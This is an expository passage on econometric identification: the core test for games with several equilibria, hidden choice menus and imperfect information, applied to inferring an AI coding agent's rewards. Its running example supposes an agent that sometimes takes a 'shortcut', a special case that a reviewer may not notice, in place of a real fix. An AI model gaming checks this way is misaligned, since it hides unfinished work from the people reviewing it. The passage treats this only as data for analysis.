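Galichon and Henry's first example is a game by Jovanovic in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. A firm that enters pays a cost and earns $\theta$ only if the other firm enters too, like two shops that attract customers only as a pair. The firms know both costs, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. The researcher knows only that each cost is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that $\theta$ is positive and at most 1. Cooper's joining example has the same structure, except that the two people share one cost.

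Here too, both staying out is always an equilibrium, and both entering is another if neither cost exceeds $\theta$. Leaving aside equilibria in which the firms randomise, the prediction set is

$$G(\epsilon;\theta)=\begin{cases}\{\text{neither},\ \text{both}\} & \text{if } \epsilon_1\le\theta \text{ and } \epsilon_2\le\theta,\\ \{\text{neither}\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first case has probability $\theta^2$. If $\theta=0.8$, for example, there are two equilibria in 64% of markets.

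A selection rule $\pi(y\mid\epsilon,X)$ completes the model. It gives the probability of each outcome for each value of the latent variable, with zero probability for outcomes outside the prediction set. In the entry game, it amounts to a function $s(\epsilon)$, the probability that both firms enter when their costs allow it. The firms might always enter, toss a coin, or enter only when their combined cost is low. The function can take a different value at every point of a square with side $\theta$, so it is an infinite-dimensional unknown.

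A selection rule is compatible with the data if averaging it over the latent variable gives the observed frequencies:

$$P(y\mid X)=\int \pi(y\mid\epsilon,X)\,d\nu(\epsilon\mid X;\theta)\quad\text{for every outcome } y.$$

The identified set under Jovanovic's criterion contains every $\theta$ with a compatible selection rule, but applying the criterion directly would require searching a space of functions for each candidate $\theta$.

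Molinari describes how earlier researchers avoided this search. Some required the model to have a unique outcome for every value of the latent variable. In a two-firm entry game, this means assuming that at least one firm's decision doesn't affect the other's profit, although researchers usually want to measure that effect. Others assumed a selection rule, for instance that the most profitable firm moves first. Molinari warns that the choice of rule can change the estimates, and that researchers may have no basis in theory or data for preferring one rule over another.

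### The capacity of a set of outcomes

Galichon and Henry remove the selection rule from the problem by asking how much probability each set of outcomes could receive. For a set of outcomes $A$, define

$$\mathcal L(A\mid X;\theta)=\nu\big(\epsilon:\ G(\epsilon\mid X;\theta)\cap A\neq\varnothing\big).$$

The largest probability that the model can give to $A$ is the probability that the prediction set contains at least one outcome in $A$, since a selection rule can choose an outcome in $A$ whenever there is one (Koh, 2022, *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*).

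In the entry game, "neither" is always an equilibrium, so its capacity is 1. The capacity of "both" is $\theta^2$, which is 0.64 when $\theta=0.8$, so the two capacities add up to 1.64. The sum exceeds 1 because it counts the markets with two equilibria twice, once for each outcome. One selection rule can give "neither" a probability of 1, and another can give "both" a probability of 0.64, but no single rule can produce these two probabilities together.

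The function $\mathcal L$ is a Choquet capacity. It is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the set of all outcomes, and it never falls when the set grows. Unlike a probability distribution, its value for the union of two disjoint sets need not equal the sum of its values for each. If every prediction set had a single member, $\mathcal L$ would be the ordinary probability distribution of outcomes that the model predicts.

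The capacity also gives lower bounds. If $A^c$ contains all the outcomes outside $A$, then an upper bound on the probability of $A^c$ is a lower bound on the probability of $A$:

$$P(A\mid X)\ \ge\ 1-\mathcal L(A^c\mid X;\theta)=\nu\big(\epsilon:\ G(\epsilon\mid X;\theta)\subseteq A\big).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that every outcome the model allows lies in $A$. When this happens, the selected outcome is in $A$ whatever the selection rule.

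The core of a capacity $\mathcal L$ is the set of probability distributions $Q$ with $Q(A)\le\mathcal L(A)$ for every set $A$. The name comes from cooperative game theory. Suppose several towns share the cost of a water system, and $\mathcal L(A)$ is what the towns in group $A$ would pay to build one together without the others. A division of the cost is in the core if it charges no group $A$ more than $\mathcal L(A)$, so no group has a reason to leave.

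### Theorem 1 and its proof

Galichon and Henry's Theorem 1 states that $\theta$ belongs to the identified set exactly when the observed distribution lies in the core:

$$\Theta_I=\big\{\theta:\ P(A\mid X)\le\mathcal L(A\mid X;\theta)\ \text{ for every set of outcomes } A\big\}.$$

The inequalities no longer involve the selection rule, and they must hold for every value of $X$ that occurs in the data, except for a set of values with total probability zero. Each subset of the $n$ possible outcomes gives one inequality. Those for the empty set and the full set always hold, which leaves $2^n-2$ to check for each value of $X$. That means 6 for three outcomes and 510 for nine, although many may be redundant.

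One direction of the theorem takes two lines to prove. Fix a value of the latent variable. A selection rule gives the set $A$ a total probability of at most 1, and gives it 0 if the prediction set contains nothing from $A$. Therefore

$$\sum_{y\in A}\pi(y\mid\epsilon,X)\ \le\ \mathbf 1\{G(\epsilon\mid X;\theta)\cap A\neq\varnothing\}.$$

Averaging both sides over the latent variable gives $\mathcal L(A\mid X;\theta)$ on the right and, if the selection rule is compatible with the data, $P(A\mid X)$ on the left. So if even one set of outcomes is more frequent than its capacity, no selection rule can make that $\theta$ compatible with the data.

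The converse is harder to prove. If all the inequalities hold, then for each set of outcomes some selection rule makes that set frequent enough. But the rule may differ from set to set, and the theorem requires a single rule that gets every frequency right.

Finding that rule is a matching problem. A rule may treat two values of the latent variable differently even if they have the same prediction set, but averaging the rule over all values that share a prediction set does not change the frequency of any outcome. We therefore only need to decide how to divide the cases with each prediction set among the outcomes in that set.

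An invented example has 100 towns, each with room for one shop, and four firms, A, B, C and D. In every town, exactly two of the firms could cover their costs if they opened alone, and either one opening alone is an equilibrium. A candidate $\theta$ implies that the two viable firms are A and B in 40 towns, B and C in 20, and C and D in 40. The researcher cannot see which two firms are viable in a given town, but observes that A opened in 30 towns, B in 25, C in 20 and D in 25. The table shows one way to match the towns with the outcomes.

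| Viable firms | Towns | A opens | B opens | C opens | D opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 30 | 10 | – | – |
| B and C | 20 | – | 15 | 5 | – |
| C and D | 40 | – | – | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 |

Each row of the table gives part of a selection rule. When A and B are both viable, for example, A opens three quarters of the time. This $\theta$ therefore belongs to the identified set.

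Now suppose A opened in 35 towns, B in 40, C in 15 and D in 10. That makes 75 towns where A or B opened, but there are only 60 where at least one of them is viable. The set containing A and B therefore violates its inequality, and no matching exists.

By Hall's marriage theorem, a classic result in combinatorics, this is the only kind of obstacle possible. Every member of one group can be matched with a different acceptable partner from another group if and only if every set of $k$ members has at least $k$ acceptable partners between them.

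Artstein (1983), in *Distributions of random sets and random selections*, proved a similar result for random sets. Suppose chance determines a set, and some rule then picks a point from it. A probability distribution can describe the picked point if and only if, for every closed set, the probability it assigns to that set is at most the probability that the random set intersects it. A prediction set is a random set because it depends on the latent variable, so Artstein's inequalities are the same as those of the core test. In 2011, Molinari, Arie Beresteanu and Ilya Molchanov used them to derive the same identified set as Galichon and Henry. *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026) uses Artstein's theorem to prove that its bounds are sharp when some of the data are missing or known only to lie in an interval.

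Galichon and Henry approached the problem through optimal transport, the theory of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest cost. Henry (2022), in *Optimal transport theory in incomplete econometric models*, sets the cost of pairing a latent value with an outcome at 0 if the model allows the pair and 1 if it does not. A candidate $\theta$ belongs to the identified set exactly when some pairing has an average cost of zero. A duality theorem by Leonid Kantorovich turns the lowest possible cost into a statement about sets of outcomes:

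$$\min\ \text{cost}=\max_A\ \big[P(A)-\mathcal L(A\mid\theta)\big].$$

For the second set of shop openings, both sides equal 0.15. The frequency of A or B exceeds its capacity by 15 percentage points, and at least 15 of the 100 towns would have to contain a shop that could not cover its costs.

A short proof of the converse is possible when there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose no selection rule reproduces $P$. The distributions that selection rules can produce form a closed convex set, since a mixture of two rules is another rule. A point outside such a set can be separated from it, so one can give each outcome a score $f(y)$ whose average under $P$ is higher than under any selection rule. The rule with the highest average score always chooses the best outcome in the prediction set, so

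$$\mathbb E_P[f(Y)]\ >\ \mathbb E_\nu\Big[\max_{y\in G(\epsilon)} f(y)\Big].$$

Adding a constant makes all the scores non-negative without affecting the inequality. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over all thresholds $v\ge 0$, of the probability that the quantity is at least $v$. The best score in a prediction set is at least $v$ exactly when the prediction set contains an outcome from $\{f\ge v\}$, the set of outcomes that score at least $v$. The inequality therefore becomes

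$$\int_0^\infty P(\{f\ge v\})\,dv\ >\ \int_0^\infty \mathcal L(\{f\ge v\})\,dv.$$

This can hold only if $P(\{f\ge v\})>\mathcal L(\{f\ge v\})$ for some $v$. So if no selection rule can reproduce a distribution, that distribution must violate at least one of the core inequalities. Galichon and Henry's proof moves from scores to sets in a similar way and also covers infinitely many outcomes.

### The entry game in numbers

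Let $p$ be the observed share of markets that both firms enter, and suppose neither firm enters in the rest. The theorem then requires $p\le\theta^2$ and $1-p\le 1$. The second inequality always holds, so the identified set is $[\sqrt p,\,1]$. If both firms enter 25% of markets, $\theta$ can be any value from 0.5 to 1.

If we knew the selection rule, the set would shrink to one value. If the firms enter in a fraction $q$ of the markets where both could, then $p=q\theta^2$ and $\theta=\sqrt{p/q}$. The table shows $\theta$ under some selection rules when $p=0.25$.

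| What the firms do when both could enter | Implied $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Always enter | 0.50 |
| Toss one coin to decide whether both enter | 0.71 |
| Enter if their costs add up to at most $\theta$ | 0.71 |
| Enter in a quarter of these markets | 1.00 |

The coin toss and the rule based on combined costs describe different behaviour, but each leads to entry in half of the markets where entry is possible. They therefore imply the same $\theta$, and the data cannot distinguish them. The data can still reject any selection rule under which the firms enter in less than a quarter of these markets, because $\theta$ would then have to exceed 1, which the model excludes.

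The choice between these rules affects predictions. Suppose a trade association persuades the firms to enter whenever both could. They would then enter a share $\theta^2$ of all markets. If $\theta=0.5$, the association changes nothing, because the firms already enter whenever both can. If $\theta=1$, it raises the share from 25% to 100%. A researcher who assumes that firms always enter when both can has therefore also assumed that the association has no effect.

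The lower limit of 0.5 depends on the assumed distribution of costs. If the costs could have any distribution, they might all be close to zero, and even a tiny $\theta$ would then allow both firms to enter every market. The core test doesn't assume anything about how the players choose between equilibria, but it requires the distribution of the latent variable.

The model can also fail the test for every $\theta$. It never allows one firm to enter alone, so that outcome has a capacity of zero. If one firm entered alone in even 1% of markets, the identified set would be empty.

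Observed conditions can narrow the set. Suppose both firms enter 25% of markets in one region and 49% in another, and $\theta$ and the distribution of costs are the same in both. The data from the second region then require $\theta\ge 0.7$, even if firms in the two regions choose between equilibria in different ways.

Koh's study of whether Walmart and Kmart opened stores in 2,065 US counties shows how much a selection assumption can affect an estimate. Koh estimated how much a rival's presence lowers a chain's profit, measured in standard deviations of the unobserved part of profit. Three models assumed that the first mover was the more profitable chain, Walmart, or Kmart, and gave estimates of −0.12, −0.11 and −0.12 respectively. A fourth, which used only the number of entrants and treated the chains more symmetrically, gave −0.38. When Koh used the core inequalities instead, values from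 −0.86 to −0.10 could not be ruled out. Dropping the selection assumption explains only part of this width, because the range also allows for sampling error at the 99% level and for a shock that affects both chains. Still, the close agreement among the first three estimates is weak evidence that the data determine the effect precisely.

### Why checking single outcomes is not enough

Before the core test, researchers derived inequalities that hold under any selection rule, but applied them to one outcome at a time. In 2004, Donald Andrews, Steven Berry and Panle Jia used the upper bound, that an outcome cannot occur more often than it is an equilibrium. In 2009, Federico Ciliberto and Elie Tamer also used the lower bound, that an outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium. Both bounds are correct, but they can allow values that the core test excludes.

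Even in a game with two players and two actions, observed frequencies can satisfy the upper bound on each outcome when the model can't produce them. Galichon and Henry describe two siblings who each choose whether to take part in a decision about their parent's care. For some values of the latent variable, there are two equilibria, each with a different sibling taking part alone. Suppose that the only equilibrium is for the first sibling to take part alone in 20% of families, and for the second to take part alone in another 20%, while both outcomes are equilibria in a further 20%. Each outcome then has a capacity of 40%. If the researcher observes each in 40% of families, both satisfy their upper bounds. But together they occur in 80% of families, and at least one of them is an equilibrium in only 60%.

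Ciliberto and Tamer's lower bounds detect this error. In the other 40% of families, the equilibrium must be that both siblings take part or that neither does, but these outcomes occur too rarely. Molinari reports that the upper and lower bounds together are sharp for entry games with two players and two actions. With more players or actions, they generally give only an outer region.

Single-outcome bounds can miss a violation, as the four-firm example shows. In the second set of openings, A, B, C and D opened in 35, 40, 15 and 10 towns. Their capacities are 40, 60, 60 and 40 towns, so every upper bound holds. Every lower bound is zero, and so also holds, because one firm opening alone is never the only equilibrium. Yet A and B together opened in 15 more towns than the profits allow, which violates only the inequality for the pair, or equivalently the lower bound for C and D.

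Galichon and Henry compared the core test with the upper bounds on single outcomes in a larger entry game, with two types of firm and up to two firms of each type. For one set of frequencies, the core test determined two of the three parameters exactly, while the upper bounds left a large region of possible values for them. For many other frequencies, no parameter value passed the core test but some satisfied the upper bounds, so a researcher who used only the upper bounds would not have discovered that the model was wrong.

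The loss can also be small. In a simulated two-firm game, Koh set the effect of a competitor to −0.5 and let all four payoff parameters vary. The core test limited this effect to between −0.910 and −0.055, and the upper bounds on single outcomes limited it to between −0.939 and −0.030. But when Koh fixed one firm's parameters at their true values, the core test determined the other firm's parameters exactly, while the upper bounds still left a region around them.

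For Walmart and Kmart, the upper bounds on single outcomes put the effect of a rival between −0.95 and 0, so they could not rule out zero effect. The core inequalities narrow this to between −0.86 and −0.10, which does rule it out. However, Koh found the narrower range by a numerical search, which may have missed values near the ends of the range.

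## Applying the core test to a single agent

Galichon and Henry's theorem does not require more than one player. It covers any model that allows several outcomes for the same value of a latent variable, including a model of an agent that overlooks some of its options or chooses a suboptimal one. Econometricians have used the same inequalities for single decision-makers whose menus of options are hidden. The IRL version of the test, and the two results showing when it reduces to known formulas, are short derivations from the theorem, but no published work appears to state them.

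| Core test for games | Core test for one agent |
|---|---|
| Payoff parameter $\theta$ | Reward function $r$ |
| Outcome $Y$ | Action $a$ |
| Observed conditions $X$ | State $s$ |
| Latent variable $\epsilon$ | Anything that affects the choice and is missing from the record |
| Prediction set: the equilibria | Prediction set: the optimal actions |
| Selection rule: which equilibrium occurs | Selection rule: how the agent breaks ties |
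| Observed frequencies $P(Y\mid X)$ | Policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ |

A reward $r$ passes the test if, in every state $s$ and for every set of actions $K$,

$$\pi(K\mid s)\ \le\ \mathcal L(K\mid s;r),$$

where $\mathcal L(K\mid s;r)$ is the probability that at least one action in $K$ is optimal.

### Two cases where the test gives nothing new

If the record contains everything that affects the agent's choice, there is no latent variable, and the prediction set in state $s$ is the set of actions with the highest $Q(s,a)$. The capacity of $K$ is then 1 if $K$ contains an optimal action and 0 if it does not. Inequalities with a capacity of 1 always hold. The others reduce to a single requirement that the agent never takes a suboptimal action. The core therefore consists of every probability distribution over the optimal actions.

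This is the feasible reward set under exact optimality. Metelli and colleagues state their conditions in terms of $Q^\pi$, which assumes the agent follows its own policy after the current action, while the core test uses $Q$, which assumes the best possible behaviour after it. The two sets of conditions are equivalent. If the agent takes only optimal actions in every state, its policy is optimal and $Q^\pi=Q$. Conversely, if changing a single action does not improve on the policy in any state, the policy is optimal.

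Now suppose that the value of each action includes a random shock, which the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\epsilon_a$. If the shocks have a joint density, two actions tie only when the difference between their shocks equals one exact number, and this has probability zero. The prediction set then almost always contains a single action, so the capacity is an ordinary probability distribution. The core test requires $\pi(K\mid s)\le\mathcal L(K\mid s;r)$ for $K$ and also for its complement, which gives

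$$1-\pi(K\mid s)\ \le\ 1-\mathcal L(K\mid s;r).$$

Both inequalities can hold only if $\pi(K\mid s)=\mathcal L(K\mid s;r)$, so the test becomes an equation between observed and predicted frequencies. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale $\lambda$, the predicted frequencies are the softmax probabilities, and the rewards that pass the test are those given by Cao and colleagues' formula.

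The core test therefore adds something only when a latent variable affects the choice and, with positive probability, leaves several actions possible. This could plausibly happen because the agent overlooks some actions, tolerates small losses, or lacks information the observer cannot reconstruct. Exact ties will rarely be the cause.

### Hidden menus

A hidden menu is the subset of available actions that the agent considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they noticed its flashy packaging. The shopper never noticed that the shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

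Freedman and her co-authors simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route and a robot infers the reward behind it. In the median case, a wrong assumption about the menu did no harm, because the robot usually behaved the same way anyway. But some mistakes did a lot of harm. The worst occurred when the person had not considered the best route, the robot assumed they had, and the person had also considered routes that the robot left out of the menu. In one example, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. They demonstrated a long route through lava, although a route that ended elsewhere would have avoided it, and the robot drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward.

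One response is to model how menus form, but this requires assumptions that the data often don't support. Molinari compares them to assumptions about equilibrium selection. The alternative is to treat the menu as part of the selection rule and leave it unspecified.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) does this with two assumptions. The first is that person $i$ values alternative $c$ at $W(x_{ic},\nu_i;\delta)$, where $x_{ic}$ contains observed attributes and $\nu_i$ unobserved tastes. The researcher knows the function $W$ and the distribution of tastes except for a finite number of parameters. Tastes have a continuous distribution and are independent of the observed attributes. The second assumption is that every menu contains at least $\kappa$ alternatives, where $\kappa$ is a known number of at least 2. Menus can otherwise form in any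 way, including ways that depend on tastes. For example, a person who dislikes risk might never look at risky options.

The prediction set $D^*_\kappa$ contains the $n-\kappa+1$ best of the $n$ alternatives. A person chooses an alternative only if everything else on the menu is worse, so at least $\kappa-1$ alternatives must rank below it. With five alternatives and menus of at least three, the person may choose any of their top three.

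Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that a parameter $\theta=(\delta,\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ describes the distribution of tastes, belongs to the identified set exactly when

$$\Pr(d\in K\mid x)\ \le\ P\big(D^*_\kappa(x,\nu;\delta)\cap K\neq\varnothing;\gamma\big)\quad\text{for every } K \text{ with fewer than } \kappa \text{ alternatives.}$$

Here $d$ is the observed choice. Sets of $\kappa$ or more alternatives need no check, because each must include one of the $n-\kappa+1$ best. If the inequalities hold, Artstein's theorem implies that some rule picks from the prediction sets and reproduces the observed choices. A menu containing the picked alternative and the $\kappa-1$ worst ones explains each pick.

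With $\kappa=1$, the theorem rules nothing out, because every choice could be the only option the person considered. Researchers who can't exclude one-option menus can instead assume that the share of such menus is at most some $q<1$. The right-hand side then becomes $q+(1-q)\,P(D^*_2\cap K\neq\varnothing)$, and the theorem rules out less as $q$ grows.

### Insurance deductibles

Barseghyan and colleagues applied the theorem to 111,890 US households that bought car collision insurance. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a claim that it would pay itself, and a lower deductible meant a higher premium. The choices were $100 (1.1% of households), $200 (15.2%), $250 (13.7%), $500 (65.4%) and $1,000 (4.6%). The researchers assumed that each household maximises expected utility and considered at least three of the five deductibles. They also assumed that risk aversion doesn't depend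 on wealth and follows a flexible distribution over a plausible range.

Risk aversion is easier to interpret in dollars. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, a household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 on top of the expected loss of $100. This range is a 95% confidence interval, so it includes sampling error. The data are also consistent with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk.

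Two models that specify how menus form gave much narrower ranges. The range is $115 to $117 if all menus of a given size are equally likely, and $211 to $216 if each deductible enters the menu independently with its own probability. The ranges don't overlap, so their precision comes from the assumptions about menus. The data reject the first model.

The researchers then added the assumption that the size of a household's menu does not depend on its risk aversion. Under that assumption, at most 24% of households considered every deductible, so a restricted menu is needed to explain the choices of more than three in four.

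The $200 deductible is a large part of the reason, because more households chose it than chose $100 and $250 combined, even though it was almost never the best of the five options. For every household, lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 raised the premium by exactly as much as lowering it from $200 to $100, but bought only $50 of extra cover instead of $100. A risk-neutral household that finds the first reduction worthwhile should therefore take the second as well, whatever its chance of an accident. The same was true at plausible levels of risk aversion for virtually every household in the data.

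Hidden menus explain this pattern easily, since a household may have chosen $200 because it never considered the better alternative. Random shocks to preferences do not explain it. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that in standard logit and probit models, an option that is always worse than at least one of two others must be chosen less often than those two combined. An IRL method based on softmax choice would have the same difficulty.

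Hidden menus and random shocks can also occur together, which makes the data less informative. When the researchers added shocks with a standard deviation of half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, they could no longer rule out that every household was risk-neutral.

### The coding agent under three models

The coding agent chose a fix 60% of the time, the shortcut 30% and asking 10%. If the agent is exactly optimal, all three actions must have equal rewards. If it instead follows a softmax rule with temperature $\lambda$, the reward for the shortcut is $0.69\lambda$ lower than for a fix, and the reward for asking is $1.79\lambda$ lower.

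To model hidden menus, suppose a fix is worth 1, asking is worth 0, and the shortcut is worth $\theta-u$. Here $u$ measures a drawback that varies between tasks, such as the risk that a reviewer notices the special case. The agent knows $u$, but the developer knows only that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent considers at least two of the three actions and takes the best one it considers.

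The prediction set contains the two best actions. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, a fix is always best. The shortcut comes second when $u<\theta$, which has probability $\theta$, and asking comes second otherwise. The prediction set is therefore {fix, shortcut} with probability $\theta$ and {fix, ask} with probability $1-\theta$.

| Set of actions | Observed frequency | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | 0.6 | 1 |
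| Shortcut | 0.3 | $\theta$ |
| Ask | 0.1 | $1-\theta$ |
| Any two actions | 0.4 to 0.9 | 1 |

The core test requires $0.3\le\theta$ and $0.1\le 1-\theta$, so $\theta$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9. This excludes values below 0 or above 1, where either the shortcut or asking would always rank last and the agent would never choose it.

Every value in the interval has a selection rule that reproduces the record. If $\theta=0.5$, for example, the shortcut comes second in 50 of 100 tasks. The agent overlooks the fix and takes the shortcut in 30 of these, and fixes the bug in the other 20. In the remaining 50 tasks, asking comes second, and the agent asks in 10 and fixes the bug in 40.

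On a scale where a fix is worth 1 and asking is worth 0, the average value of the shortcut is $\theta-0.5$, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The developer therefore can't tell whether the agent on average prefers the shortcut to asking, although it takes the shortcut three times as often. Softmax choice implies that the agent does prefer the shortcut and values it at 0.61, which is above the range that the hidden-menu model allows.

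This disagreement is partly due to the assumed spread of $u$. If $u$ varied between 0 and 2, the range for the average would double to between −0.4 and 0.8, and would include 0.61. If $u$ didn't vary at all, an agent that considers at least two actions would never take the worst one. Since the record contains all three actions, the two lowest rewards would have to be equal.

The result also depends on the assumed menu size. If the agent always considered all three actions, it would always fix the bug, and the record would contradict the model. If it considered only one action in up to 10% of tasks, any $\theta$ above about 0.22 would fit. If that share could reach 30%, no value of $\theta$ could be ruled out.

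The model also assumes that a fix is better than asking. Since the agent takes a fix whenever it considers one, the developer learns from the 60% only how often the agent considers a fix, not whether a fix is better.

An assumption about how menus relate to $u$ can reduce the interval to a point. In the 40% of tasks where the agent overlooks the fix, its only options are the shortcut and asking. If overlooking the fix is independent of $u$, the agent takes the shortcut in a share $\theta$ of these tasks, so $0.4\,\theta=0.3$ and $\theta=0.75$. But the two may well be related, since a tangled codebase could make the fix harder to think of and the special case easier to hide.

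### Partial knowledge of the menus

A developer may have some idea of how menus form without being certain. Epstein and Patel (2026), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, extend the core test to such cases. Their model has a finite number of decision rules $d$, each of which specifies the choice $d(A)$ from every menu $A$. The unknown is the share $Q(d)$ of choices made under each rule. For every rule, the analyst states which distributions of menus are possible. Let $\nu_d$ be the lowest probability that these distributions give to each set of menus. Then $Q$ fits the observed frequencies $P$ if and only if

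$$P(K)\ \ge\ \sum_d Q(d)\,\nu_d\big(\{A: d(A)\in K\}\big)\quad\text{for every set of alternatives } K.$$

These are lower bounds, but each lower bound on a set is an upper bound on its complement, as in the original core test.

The theorem requires each $\nu_d$ to be convex, meaning $\nu_d(B\cup C)+\nu_d(B\cap C)\ge\nu_d(B)+\nu_d(C)$ for any two sets of menus $B$ and $C$. It also requires the possible menu distributions to be exactly those that satisfy the lower bounds in $\nu_d$. The proof is short and uses the known result that the core of an average of convex capacities equals the average of their cores.

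In one case, called contamination, the analyst has a best guess about the menus but allows that a fraction $\alpha$ of them may come from any other distribution. The coding example has two decision rules, since a fix always ranks first and either the shortcut or asking ranks second. Their shares are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. Suppose the developer's best guess is that the agent overlooks the fix in 40% of tasks under both rules. Applying the theorem to the 60/30/10 record gives the following intervals.

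| Fraction $\alpha$ of menus that may differ from the best guess | Values of $\theta$ that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.90 |

The first row matches the answer under independence, and the last matches the interval for unrestricted menus. The developer can report the whole table and let readers decide how much to trust the guess.

The theorem also covers other kinds of partial knowledge, such as upper and lower limits on the probability of each menu. The random-set method that Barseghyan and colleagues use does not extend to all of these. However, Epstein and Patel's framework lets the menu distribution vary freely from one rule to another, so it cannot incorporate the knowledge that all rules share one unknown distribution. That knowledge would narrow the set further, and in the coding example it would be enough on its own to give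 $\theta=0.75$.

Recording the menus may not solve the problem. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, proves that if menus depend on preferences, rational people can generate any pattern of choices from observed menus. Wang's example is a delivery platform where half of the users prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The platform adds a second, overpriced sushi restaurant to the menus of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Nobody orders from it, but the first sushi restaurant gets 90% of orders when the second is on the menu and 10% when it isn't, so adding an unattractive alternative appears to have made the first restaurant more appealing.

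Combining choices with the frequency of each menu corrects the mistake. Everyone chose between the first sushi restaurant and the pizzeria, whether or not the second sushi restaurant was there, and half chose the sushi restaurant. If the platform showed everyone only these two restaurants, exactly half would choose sushi. If it showed everyone all three, between 45% and 50% would choose the first sushi restaurant, because 5% of users chose it without seeing the second one, which they might have preferred. Wang derives bounds of this kind for any set of menus by matching types of preference with observed choices, much as Hall's theorem matches towns with shops.

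The same problem arises when a developer compares tasks in which a coding agent could contact the user with tasks in which it could not. If the system offers that option mainly for ambiguous tasks, the difference in behaviour partly reflects differences between the tasks.

### Near-optimal actions

An agent may also consider every action but accept any whose value is within some tolerance $\eta$ of the best. If there is no latent variable, the derivation for exact optimality still applies, and the core contains every distribution over the near-optimal actions. The 60/30/10 record then shows only that the three rewards lie within $\eta$ of one another. The frequencies don't matter, whereas Kim and colleagues' limit on the average loss allows rare actions to be worse than common ones.

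Frequencies matter again once the values include shocks. Take a record with only fixes and shortcuts, and let $p$ be the share of fixes and $\Delta$ the value of a fix minus the value of a shortcut. With the shocks that produce softmax choice, a fix is acceptable with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\Delta+\eta)/\lambda})$. The core test requires this to be at least $p$. The corresponding condition for shortcuts replaces $\Delta$ with $-\Delta$ and $p$ with $1-p$. Solving both for $\Delta$ gives

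$$\lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\eta\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ \lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\eta.$$

If the agent fixes the bug twice as often as it takes the shortcut, $\Delta$ is within $\eta$ of $0.69\lambda$. With zero tolerance, the interval shrinks to the softmax answer, $\Delta=0.69\lambda$. As the shocks become negligible, the interval becomes $-\eta\le\Delta\le\eta$, and if the tolerance is also zero, only exact indifference remains. Both collapse results are therefore limits of this formula. The record contains no information about $\eta$, since a larger tolerance always fits at least as well.

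### Hidden information

An agent that considers every action and tolerates no loss can still choose badly if it doesn't know what its actions will lead to. Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, study a single decision-maker who starts with a prior belief about the payoffs, may learn more before choosing, and then maximises expected utility. They place no restriction on what the decision-maker learns.

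Suppose a coding agent either attempts a fix or asks the user. An attempt succeeds in 60% of tasks. Success is worth 1, failure is worth $-c$, and asking is worth 0. The developer sees only that the agent attempts a fix in 90% of tasks.

If the agent always knew whether it would succeed, it would attempt any of the 40% of tasks it would fail only if failure carried no penalty, so $c=0$. If it knew only that its success rate was 60%, it would have to be indifferent between attempting and asking, so $0.6-0.4c=0$ and $c=1.5$. But the agent might also recognise a quarter of the tasks it would fail and ask only on those. Its attempts would then succeed in 60 of 90 cases, and attempting would be worthwhile for any $c$ up to 2. If we don't restrict what the agent might know, every $c$ from 0 to 2 fits the record.

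The core test does not apply directly here because it needs a known distribution for the latent variable, here the agent's belief at the time of choice. We know only that these beliefs average out to the prior. Gualdani and Sinha instead use a result by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, which replaces everything the agent might learn with an imaginary adviser who knows the true state and recommends an action. The recommendations must be good enough that the agent never gains by ignoring one. The choice frequencies that such advisers can produce form a convex set, so linear programming can check whether a candidate reward fits the data.

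Gualdani and Sinha applied this method to a survey of voters in the UK's 2017 general election. They assumed that voters knew how far each party's positions were from their own on a few prominent issues, but might not know how they would judge the party's candidates or its views on more technical matters. Several conclusions about voters' preferences held when the researchers assumed full information, or none, but became unclear when they did not restrict what else voters might know.

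### Decisions with several steps

In all of these examples, the task ends after one choice. In a longer task, the value of an action also depends on what the agent expects to do later. This causes no difficulty under exact optimality, because how the agent breaks ties doesn't change the value of a state, or under softmax choice, because the soft value already accounts for future shocks.

With hidden menus, by contrast, the selection rule affects how much reward the agent collects. In the hidden-menu model with $\theta=0.5$, the agent takes the shortcut in 30 of the 50 tasks where $u$ is below 0.5. If these are the 30 with the lowest cost, a shortcut is worth 0.35 on average, and the average task is worth 0.705. If they are the 30 with the highest cost, a shortcut is worth 0.15 on average, and the average task is worth 0.645. The reward function and the record are the same in both cases.

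Suppose the agent can accept or decline the task at an earlier step. To infer the reward for declining, the developer needs to know what the agent thinks the task is worth. If the agent correctly anticipates its own oversights, it values the task at between 0.645 and 0.705. If it expects to consider every action when the time comes, it expects to fix the bug and values the task at 1. If the agent considers both options at the earlier step and always accepts, then, ignoring discounting, declining could be worth up to 0.705 in the first case and up to 1 in the second. A model of hidden menus over several steps therefore has to specify both the later menus and what the agent expects them to be.

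A tolerance for small losses raises the same problem. An agent that loses up to $\eta$ at every step can lose up to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is $10\eta$ for a discount factor of 0.9. The developer has to decide whether the agent compares actions assuming it will behave optimally later, or takes its future losses into account.

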